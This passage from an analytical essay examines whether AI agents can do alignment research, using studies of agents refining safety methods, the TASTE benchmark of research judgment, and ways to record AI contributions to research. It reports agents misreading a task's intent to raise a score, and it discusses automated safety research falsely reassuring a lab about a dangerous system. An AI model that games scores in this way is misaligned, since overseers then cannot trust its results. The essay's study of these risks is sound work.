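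In a further test, the agents could train only methods that an AI judge rated above 60 for surprise. The winning methods were more surprising than the earlier winners and did at least as well on the benchmarks. On sycophancy, the best one closed 34 per cent of the gap. In Petri, a tool designed to provoke bad behaviour in open-ended conversations, the new power-seeking method was much safer than the earlier winner, but the new sycophancy method was worse than its predecessor and barely better than the untrained model. The agents can evidently look beyond the standard methods when the rules require it, but otherwise they had little reason to, because refining a known method was enough to raise the score.

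### Three novel solutions out of 252

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, found a similar pattern across a wider range of work. They ran seven leading models three times each on 36 tasks, 756 runs in all. The tasks came from *AutoLab* (2026), a benchmark covering model development, system optimisation, puzzles and code for graphics processors. In each task, an agent had between 2 and 12 hours to improve working but deliberately inefficient code, and was scored automatically.

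AI judges then reviewed 252 solutions, the best of three for each model and task, and accepted three as novel approaches. The strongest solutions mainly adapted or combined established techniques. Li and colleagues conclude that current agents are closer to "engineering optimizers" than to fully autonomous researchers. Kirgis and colleagues reach much the same conclusion from their two case studies.

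The figure of three depends on how reliable the judges are, and automated novelty checks can be far too strict or too lenient. The tasks also gave the agents little incentive to invent anything, since a familiar technique earned full credit if it made the code fast enough. In the original AutoLab tests, how persistently an agent measured and revised its work predicted success better than the quality of its first attempt did.

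One of Li and colleagues' measures is called Solution Framing, but it records how high an agent's best score rises and how early. An agent can therefore do well on it by quickly picking an effective known technique, but gets no credit for realising that the task is measuring the wrong thing.

### How TASTE tests judgment

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, studied work that has no automatic score. They began with 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for Anthropic's fellowship programme. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted these proposals, and filtering and some additions by hand produced a final set of 45. The same model wrote 80 new proposals for each question, and automated filters, with some human feedback, reduced each set to the three used in the test. The filters favoured proposals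 that resembled the human ones, which Baig and colleagues say improved quality but reduced novelty.

Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the 135 proposals, with four assigned to each question. They scored every proposal from 1 to 5 and stated their confidence, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, researchers who judged the same proposals agreed on which was better only 53 per cent of the time. Agreement was 68 per cent for judgments that a researcher still held with strong confidence after the discussion.

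A pair of proposals qualified for the benchmark if one researcher had strong confidence in both scores after discussion and the scores differed by at least two points. This gave 166 pairs. Baig and colleagues then limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs built from 50 proposals. That researcher's preference counts as the correct answer for the pair, and a single researcher supplied the answers for 38 of the 92 pairs.

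Baig and colleagues calculated the human figure of 77 per cent by comparing each correct answer with scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the person who supplied the answer, rather than by having people take the test. Often nobody else had scored both proposals, so they combined one person's score for the first with another's for the second. The figure covers 85 pairs, because the rest were ties. The benchmark keeps only pairs on which someone had a strong preference, so people would probably agree less often about ordinary proposals.

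Nineteen models took the test. Claude Fable 5 came first with 60 per cent, followed by Kimi K3 with 59 and Grok 4.5 with 58. Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41. Newer models were not consistently better. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored 51 per cent, while the much smaller Haiku 4.5 from October 2025 scored 56. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (Sarah Wang, 2026) reports a November rerun in which that model scored below chance and two other newer models scored near chance.

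### How much 92 pairs can show

If a model guesses on n independent pairs, the standard error of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / n). For 92 pairs this is 5.2 percentage points, so about 95 per cent of guessers would score between 40 and 60 per cent. Fable 5, with about 55 correct answers, is at the upper edge of that range. A single guesser would do at least as well roughly 4 per cent of the time. But Fable 5 was the best of 19 models, and the chance that at least one of 19 independent guessers would do as well is about one in two.

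The same calculation applies to low scores. A score below chance is evidence that a model's preferences are reliably the opposite of the researchers' only if it is below about 40 per cent. The original scores and Wang's rerun are both reasons to doubt that newer models have improved, but neither shows that they have got worse.

The gap between Fable 5 and people is better supported. The 95 per cent ranges are about 50 to 70 per cent for Fable 5 and 68 to 86 per cent for people, and the 17-point difference is about two and a half times its standard error. However, this calculation treats the pairs as independent, even though four proposals appear ten times each. On the 52 pairs without those proposals, Fable 5 scored 62 per cent and people about 70 per cent. Someone guessing would usually score between 36 and 64 per cent on that many pairs, and an eight-point difference could easily be due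 to chance. A benchmark would need about 190 independent pairs to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a model that is right 60 per cent of the time from one that guesses.

Even with more pairs, the answers treated as correct would still be preferences, because nobody has carried out the projects to see which were worthwhile. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two AI-written proposals, their favourites from a set of 40, in a real selection round without revealing the source. The selectors ranked one 37th out of 74 and the other last. Careful human judges can evidently disagree widely about the same proposal.

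### What a lab risks by letting models rank framings

The agents in the first study could improve their methods because a score soon showed them whether each one had worked. No such score exists for a framing, and the benchmarks they used already have a framing built in. The study defines deception as a model, when pressed, stating something it privately knows to be false. An agent working to raise its score on that benchmark can find a better way to prevent such statements, but it can't discover that the definition leaves out a more dangerous kind of deception.

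A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives an example from aviation. In the 1980s and 1990s, aircraft flew into the ground while their autopilots did exactly what the specifications required. More tests against the specifications would not have helped. Researchers from outside the engineering teams had to introduce the concept of "mode confusion", in which pilots misunderstand what the automation is doing. This was a conceptual contribution, but it would not have counted as an improvement by the measure the engineers were using.

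Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that automated research could convince a lab that a dangerous system is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. One reason is that agents share training data and assumptions, so they make the same mistakes. Suppose that each of five studies has a 10 per cent chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is one in 100,000. But if all five use the same definition of the flaw, and that definition has a 5 per cent chance of excluding it, the chance that all five miss it is at least 5 per cent, and adding more studies that use the definition would not lower that minimum.

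If a model also decides which proposals go ahead, it may reject the ones that would have questioned the definition. The models in TASTE gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the set question, although they were instructed not to. When both proposals in a pair were written for the same question, 42 per cent of the models' explanations were based on how well the proposals answered it. A good reframing often replaces the question, so such a judge would probably mark it down.

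Even without that bias, a judge's errors compound over repeated comparisons. Suppose a lab runs a knockout contest between eight proposals, and the judge picks the better proposal in each pair 60 per cent of the time. The best proposal must win three rounds, so it wins the contest 22 per cent of the time (0.6³), compared with 12.5 per cent if the lab chose at random. A judge who was right 77 per cent of the time would choose it in 46 per cent of contests. The lab would not notice its losses, because it would not learn what the rejected proposals might have found. It could estimate them by funding a few rejected proposals at random and comparing their results with those of the proposals the judge chose.

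People may not catch the mistakes by reading the agents' work afterwards. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three projects at the research organisation Arcadia Impact, reports that a run produces a couple of hundred batches of jargon-filled code changes. Researchers who read them often formed wrong impressions. Agents also tended to misunderstand the spirit of a task when they had a score to raise.

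### Reasons to expect better judges

*TASTE* probably underestimates what models can do. In the online discussion of the paper, one reader pointed out that the human judges had only about ten minutes per proposal, while Fable 5 reasoned only briefly and could not search the web. Fable 5's score rose from 48 to 60 per cent when it was allowed to reason for longer, though no other model improved consistently. The models also could not discuss the proposals, as the human judges did. Discussion increased agreement among the human judges more than averaging two researchers' scores did, so a model might also benefit from seeing another judge's reasons.

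Some of the models' weaknesses look fixable. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, five models improved by an average of 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs of proposals written for the same question, which is only about three more correct answers per model. The models' ratings of which proposal was more novel correlated moderately with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51) but little or not at all with the models' own. Prompting or training the models to give novelty more weight might bring their choices closer to the researchers'.

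Other tests are more encouraging. In *InsightPro*, GPT-6 Astra's scores for AI-written ideas agreed with three experts' scores about as well as the experts' scores agreed with one another. Training models specifically to judge research may also help. An earlier test, *TastyBench*, found that leading models were poor at predicting how quickly papers would gather citations. According to the research digest *Today's Overview* (2026), a model trained on citation data later beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro at predicting papers' impact, including in fields it was not trained on. The digest warns that such training favours fashionable subjects, which is a serious drawback when judging new framings, since these may have no following yet.

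*Can we safely automate alignment research?* proposes using agents that are good at measurable work to test and improve methods of evaluating research. One argument in the essay's LessWrong discussion is that ordinary science depends heavily on conceptual work, so companies have a commercial reason to make models good at it. But if that is right, training on experimental results and proofs may not be enough, unless conceptual skill develops along with other skills.

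A stronger test of that skill would use results as well as preferences. Projects in Anthropic's fellowship programme last four months, so the company could have models and researchers rank the proposals in advance, then ask outside experts to judge the finished work without seeing either ranking.

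## Recording who contributed what

A company that ranks proposals before anyone carries them out has a dated record of its judgment. Few people keep a dated record of where an idea came from, and the disputes of 2026 showed how hard it is to reconstruct one afterwards. Researchers, journals and patent offices have several ways of attributing work done with AI, but most of these methods cover responsibility for a result or how much of the work the AI did, so the source of the main idea can easily go unrecorded.

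### Scales for autonomy and significance

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, rate results from Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia on two scales, one for autonomy and one for mathematical significance. They borrowed the idea from the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. Keeping the scales separate makes sense because a machine can do trivial work entirely alone.

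The autonomy scale has three levels. H means that people produced the core mathematics and AI gave minor help, C that both contributed something essential, and A that the AI produced the core mathematics without essential human intervention. The significance scale has five levels:

| Level | Standard |
|---|---|
| 0 | Negligible novelty, suitable for a contest or a student exercise |
| 1 | New, but not enough for a research paper |
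| 2 | Publishable in a reputable research journal |
| 3 | A major advance, fit for one of the top five mathematics journals |
| 4 | A landmark of generational importance |

A paper on "eigenweights", constants that appear in a formula in arithmetic geometry, has the rating A2. Tony Feng, Zhiwei Yun and Wei Zhang had calculated some of these constants but did not know how to find them all. Aletheia worked out three general families, using techniques from a branch of combinatorics that was unfamiliar to the mathematicians. People asked the questions and wrote the paper, but the AI generated all the mathematics.

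The rating does not indicate whether the contribution was conceptual. The eigenweights result is a calculation, although bringing in techniques from another field was a real idea. A paper by Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo on systems of interacting particles is rated C2, which is less autonomous, but Aletheia supplied its overall strategy, including the key objects to study, and the mathematicians worked out the proofs. The C2 paper is probably the best place to start looking for conceptual contributions by AI.

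One of the rules could hide such a contribution. If an exchange with an AI leads a mathematician to a key idea, but the AI makes no mathematical contribution, the result counts as H. In the reef example, suppose the agent had asked whether seagrass removes something harmful from the water, and the biologist had worked out the rest. By analogy, the project would count as primarily human, even though the agent's question was the main conceptual step.

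The significance scale also has no category for rediscoveries. Feng and colleagues rate Aletheia's answer to Erdős Problem 935 as A0 in one passage, but elsewhere they list it as a rediscovery and omit it from their summary of ratings. A rating therefore needs a date and a separate entry for prior art. The date also matters at the top of the scale. In March 2026, Feng and colleagues knew of no autonomous result close to level 3. Two months later, the unit distance disproof probably reached it, since Gowers would have recommended the paper for the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the five journals used to define that level.

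Other scales have more levels but are no better at showing where an idea came from. King proposes six levels of autonomy. *AutoResearch AI* defines five, based on who controls, carries out and validates the work. It puts Google's co-scientist and both versions of the AI Scientist at the same level, where AI does much of the work and people verify it. Yet the co-scientist proposed an explanation that had eluded specialists for years, while the AI Scientist's accepted paper reported a penalty that didn't work.

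Rating each task separately is more informative. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes a mathematics and search model, does this for its developers' own use of AI. It reports that AI could run experiments independently within objectives that people had set, but had much less autonomy in designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms. Separate ratings would also make sense of Anthropic's two accounts of its enzyme finding, which describe it as an autonomous discovery and as a collaboration at every step.

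### Cards that document the exchange

Feng and colleagues also publish "human-AI interaction cards", which list the main steps of a project in order and show who took each one. The card for a paper that grew out of Erdős Problem 1051 begins with a person entering the problem and Aletheia solving it. People then proved a more general version and asked for a "meaningful, interesting generalization". Another Google system, Gemini 3 Deep Think, proposed one with a rough argument. People weakened one of its conditions, completed the proof, and found examples showing that the result was the best possible.

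This is much more useful than the paper's overall rating of C2 because it shows that an AI proposed one of the generalizations at a person's request and that people proved it. The card also links to the original prompts and outputs, so a reader can check the summary. *From Solvers to Research* cites a fixed snapshot of that collection from 2 May 2026, which is sensible because the collection has grown since its release and includes two outputs that Aletheia did not produce.

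The cards leave out most failures. Several of the papers came from unexpected successes in a wider test on research problems, most of which Aletheia made no progress on. For the harder part of the Lee and Seo paper, the mathematicians gave the same prompt to other models and found only Aletheia's answer useful. The card shows the successful exchange but not how often such exchanges succeed.

### Authorship, responsibility and disclosure

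The eigenweights paper has one author, Tony Feng, although the AI generated all its mathematics. Feng and colleagues explain that authors are accountable for everything in a paper, including whether it credits earlier work properly, and that only people can bear this responsibility. They therefore list only people as authors, even when an AI's contribution would traditionally have earned co-authorship. Such a list shows who is accountable for the paper, but not necessarily who had the ideas.

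The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors and leading journals, including *Nature*, bar AI systems from authorship because software cannot take responsibility. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, defends this position and rejects calling the agents "scientists". Pennock proposes that people who use an agent must supervise it, disclose what it contributed, and answer questions about the work.

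Mathematicians adopted similar principles in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which a working group published on 2 June 2026 after a conference of about 60 people at Leiden University the previous September. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it. *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* (Sloman, 2026) lists disclosure of AI use among the declaration's most important demands. Under the declaration, credit belongs only to people, and human authors alone are responsible for ensuring that arguments are correct and citations are complete.

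The declaration's most useful provision for judging new ideas is that authors must themselves search for the work an AI tool drew on, because these tools often fail to cite it. If authors cannot attribute an idea satisfactorily, they should say so in the paper. Readers would then at least know not to assume the idea is new.

A paper can credit only people and still give an accurate account of what an AI did, as long as that account appears elsewhere in the paper. Listing a company as the author is a poor way both to credit people and to explain what the AI did. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper lists only "OpenAI" as its author, although the European Mathematical Society notes that the paper acknowledges the joint work of mathematicians and AI models. An anonymous Belgian researcher objects in *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) that readers cannot tell who supplied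 the strategy, who developed the intermediate steps, or exactly what the agents did.

*Nature* published an editorial about this problem on 16 September, eight days after OpenAI's announcement. According to 张, it urged AI companies to work with scientists on a reliable and transparent way to recognise contributions. It also called for independent verification, more openness about how the research was done, and proper acknowledgement of earlier work.

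Disclosure rules can fail if they are vague or nobody enforces them. *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) describes reviewing for SODA 2027, a leading algorithms conference that required authors to disclose their use of AI. At least 12 of the 42 papers assigned to Kretschmer were poor and relied heavily on AI. Authors who broke the rule rarely faced a penalty, and only a few of those who followed it gave useful detail. One paper's authors admitted they had never read their submission.

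Some researchers also choose not to disclose their use of AI. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* cites a 2025 *Nature* survey in which 17 per cent of mid-career researchers said they had used AI to write part of a paper without disclosing it. That question was about writing, and asking an AI for a hypothesis leaves even less trace in the finished text.

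### Conception in patent law

Patent law makes the origin of an idea a legal question. In the United States, an inventor is someone who conceived the invention, meaning they formed a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The idea must be clear enough that a person with ordinary skill in the field could make the invention without extensive research. A goal, such as making a coating that keeps harmful bacteria off coral, is not enough.

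Conception in US patent law does not require proof that the idea works. In a 1994 case about the HIV drug AZT, a federal appeals court held that scientists at the drug company Burroughs Wellcome had conceived most of the disputed inventions before government researchers tested the drug against the virus. Confirming that it worked did not make the government researchers inventors of those. Scientists, by contrast, would usually give a large share of the credit to the people who did the decisive experiment.

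US patent law is worded so that only a person can be an inventor. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, filed patent applications that named an AI system called DABUS as the sole inventor. In 2022 the same court ruled in *Thaler v. Vidal* that the Patent Act requires an inventor to be an "individual", meaning a human being. The judges did not need to decide whether DABUS had come up with anything, and they left open whether inventions that people make with AI's help can be patented.

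In November 2025, the US Patent and Trademark Office replaced its 2024 guidance on inventions made with AI. The 2024 guidance adapted a test for joint inventors, under which a person had to have contributed significantly to the invention. The current guidance treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment or a database, and requires that a person conceived the invention. The test for joint inventors now applies only when two or more people worked on the invention.

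If a chemist asks for a coral coating and an agent returns a complete formula that the chemist had never imagined, there may be no inventor and no valid patent. The applicant therefore has a reason to emphasise the chemist's part, and the patent office normally presumes that an application names the right inventors. In publicity, however, AI companies gain by emphasising the machine's part, and Feng and colleagues point out that mathematicians also attract more attention if they overstate it. A patent application and a press release could therefore give very different accounts of the same project.

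Patent law has a useful rule for disputes over who conceived an invention first. A court will not rely on an inventor's word alone and looks for corroboration, traditionally from dated laboratory notebooks signed by a colleague.

### What a usable record contains

Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, proposes that researchers keep a modern equivalent, a short running record of the choices AI influenced. Journals ask researchers whether they used AI but not which choices it influenced, and AI now helps some of them decide what to study. *Disclosure is not documentation* similarly argues that a brief statement may be enough when AI corrected the grammar, but that more substantial uses call for a structured account of the task, the model, the prompts, what people did with the outputs, and how they checked them.

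A record of the invented reef study might look like this:

| What to record | Example | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Dated prompts | 4 May: "Why do reefs beside seagrass recover faster?" | Whether a person hinted at the answer |
| Model version and training cutoff | The exact version, trained on data up to January | Which earlier work the model could have learned from |
| Sources retrieved | 212 papers, with the search terms | Whether the agent opened the Lisbon thesis |
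| All outputs | 31 explanations, 30 of them rejected | How much selection took place |
| Human choices | 6 May: the biologist rules out temperature and asks for more on bacteria | Who steered the work towards the answer |

The last row affects who gets credit for introducing bacteria, and here the order of events matters more than how much work each side did. The opening prompt contains no hint, but if bacteria first appear in the biologist's instruction of 6 May, the agent did not introduce them. If one of the agent's explanations on 5 May mentioned bacteria, the biologist selected an idea that the agent had produced.

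Training data is the hardest part to document. An accurate cutoff date rules out training on later sources, but it doesn't show which earlier sources were included. Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, argues that as long as the training data and transcripts remain hidden, the claim that language models reason to new knowledge is not refutable. That may be too strong for a model that solves a problem nobody had solved before, but it is a fair objection when the model could have taken the idea from an obscure paper.

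Search logs are easier to keep. *Building a Safe and Transparent Workflow*, a 2025 report on using language models in clinical research, includes a checklist covering full search terms, dates, filters, retrieved passages and known errors. With this information, another researcher can see what an agent read and sometimes what it missed.

Human choices are easy to leave out of the record because people often make them away from the computer. For example, a colleague may suggest to a biologist over lunch that bacteria explain a result, and the biologist may type the idea into the agent's session a week later without mentioning the conversation. A short diary would capture more of these choices than a complete transcript of the session. Researchers also need to record why they rejected other explanations.

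Even a short statement can be specific. Kretschmer's essay opens by stating that GPT-5.6 Sol found examples and legal precedents, recalled words, and helped with the bibliography. In *A Modest Proposal*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit asks for much more for a result as large as Navier–Stokes. Woit wants OpenAI, which has not published its logs, to document the agents, the training data, the prompts and their dates. This would help with questions of priority and show whether the result came from little more than an instruction to solve the problem. Woit thinks journals could treat such a result differently from original human work.

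Journals would have to ask for such records explicitly. *Moving from disclosure to substance in AI transparency* found that papers disclosing AI use did not reliably come with shared code or data, even when the authors named the tool and described its purpose.

### Reruns as a test of contribution

A log can show that an expert gave the agent a hint, but not whether the agent needed it. Researchers can test this by rerunning the agent with and without the hint.

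Suppose the biologist's hint was to consider what seagrass removes from the water. The team runs the same agent 40 times with the same papers and data, and includes the hint in 20 of the runs. Judges who do not know which runs had the hint decide whether each final explanation contains the bacterial mechanism. They find it in 12 of the 20 runs with the hint and 1 of the 20 without it.

The hint clearly helped. If it had made no difference, a gap this large would occur only about four times in 10,000. The size of the effect is less certain, because 20 runs is a small sample. The true success rate could plausibly be from 36 to 81 per cent with the hint, and from almost zero to 25 per cent without it.

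The wording of the hint may have mattered more than its content. Barreto and Price got better results on Erdős problems when their prompts made the problems seem easier, without adding any mathematics. To test this, the reef team could run a third group with a prompt that is equally encouraging but contains no biology. If that group also succeeded in about 12 of 20 runs, the biologist would deserve credit for handling the agent well, but not for supplying the idea.

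Even a clear result doesn't settle how to divide the credit when the success depended on both contributions. Without the biologist's hint, the success rate falls from 60 to 5 per cent. If the size of that drop determines the credit, the biologist gets 92 per cent (55/60). But suppose that other biologists receive the hint without the agent, and none of them finds the mechanism. Removing the agent then lowers the success rate from 60 per cent to zero, so the same calculation gives the agent 100 per cent of the credit, and the two shares add up to 192 per cent.

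The single success without a hint also matters because it shows that the agent can reach the idea unaided. If its true success rate is 5 per cent, a laboratory that runs it 60 times has a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, though someone would still have to recognise the right explanation among the 60.

Reruns also can't show who had the idea first or where the hint came from. If the biologist had read the Lisbon thesis, much of the credit would belong to its author, however often the agent succeeded. If the log shows that the original run included the hint, a later success without it is evidence about the agent's ability, but it doesn't change how the original result came about.

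One rerun is rarely enough to show whether an agent needed human help. Aletheia's six correct solutions in the First Proof challenge came from two runs with different versions of the underlying model. One run solved four problems and the other solved five, with only three in common. A team whose single rerun of a problem failed could easily conclude, wrongly, that the original success had depended on human help.

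Once a solution is online, an agent that can search the web may find it, which is why Feng and colleagues call research problems "single use". Researchers who want to test a hint should therefore save the exact model version and the sources before they publish, then rerun the agent without live web access. Few laboratories other than the developer's can save a commercial model, so the developer would have to keep the old version available.

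### Confidentiality and cost

Complete logs can contain unpublished ideas, patients' data or a company's trade secrets. Mills says that whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries is a core question of trust. Requiring researchers to publish every prompt would add to the risk. Patents are another reason to delay publishing logs, since many countries refuse a patent if the inventor has already made the invention public. Penadés and Costa kept their phage result secret for this reason.

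A laboratory can date a private log without revealing it by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file. Changing even one character of the file changes the code, so when the laboratory later releases the log, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that nobody has altered the file since the laboratory published the hash. But the hash doesn't show that the log is complete, because the laboratory could have left out an embarrassing session. The AI company could confirm the number and dates of the sessions, unless it is a party to the dispute.

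Storing logs is much easier than reading them. Anthropic's enzyme search took 949 agent sessions, far more than a journal could expect a volunteer reviewer to read. A practical arrangement would be to publish a short card that links each important idea to its first appearance in the log, and to keep the full log for anyone who challenges the card.

Forty reruns would cost no more than $600 at the AI Scientist's price of up to $15 a paper, but up to $120,000 at the $3,000 that Kirgis and colleagues allowed for each of their research questions. A single run for Navier–Stokes would cost millions. A team can reduce the expense by saving the agent's state just before the disputed hint and restarting from there. This tests only the hint's effect, so the team would still need the earlier log to see whether the agent had already had help.
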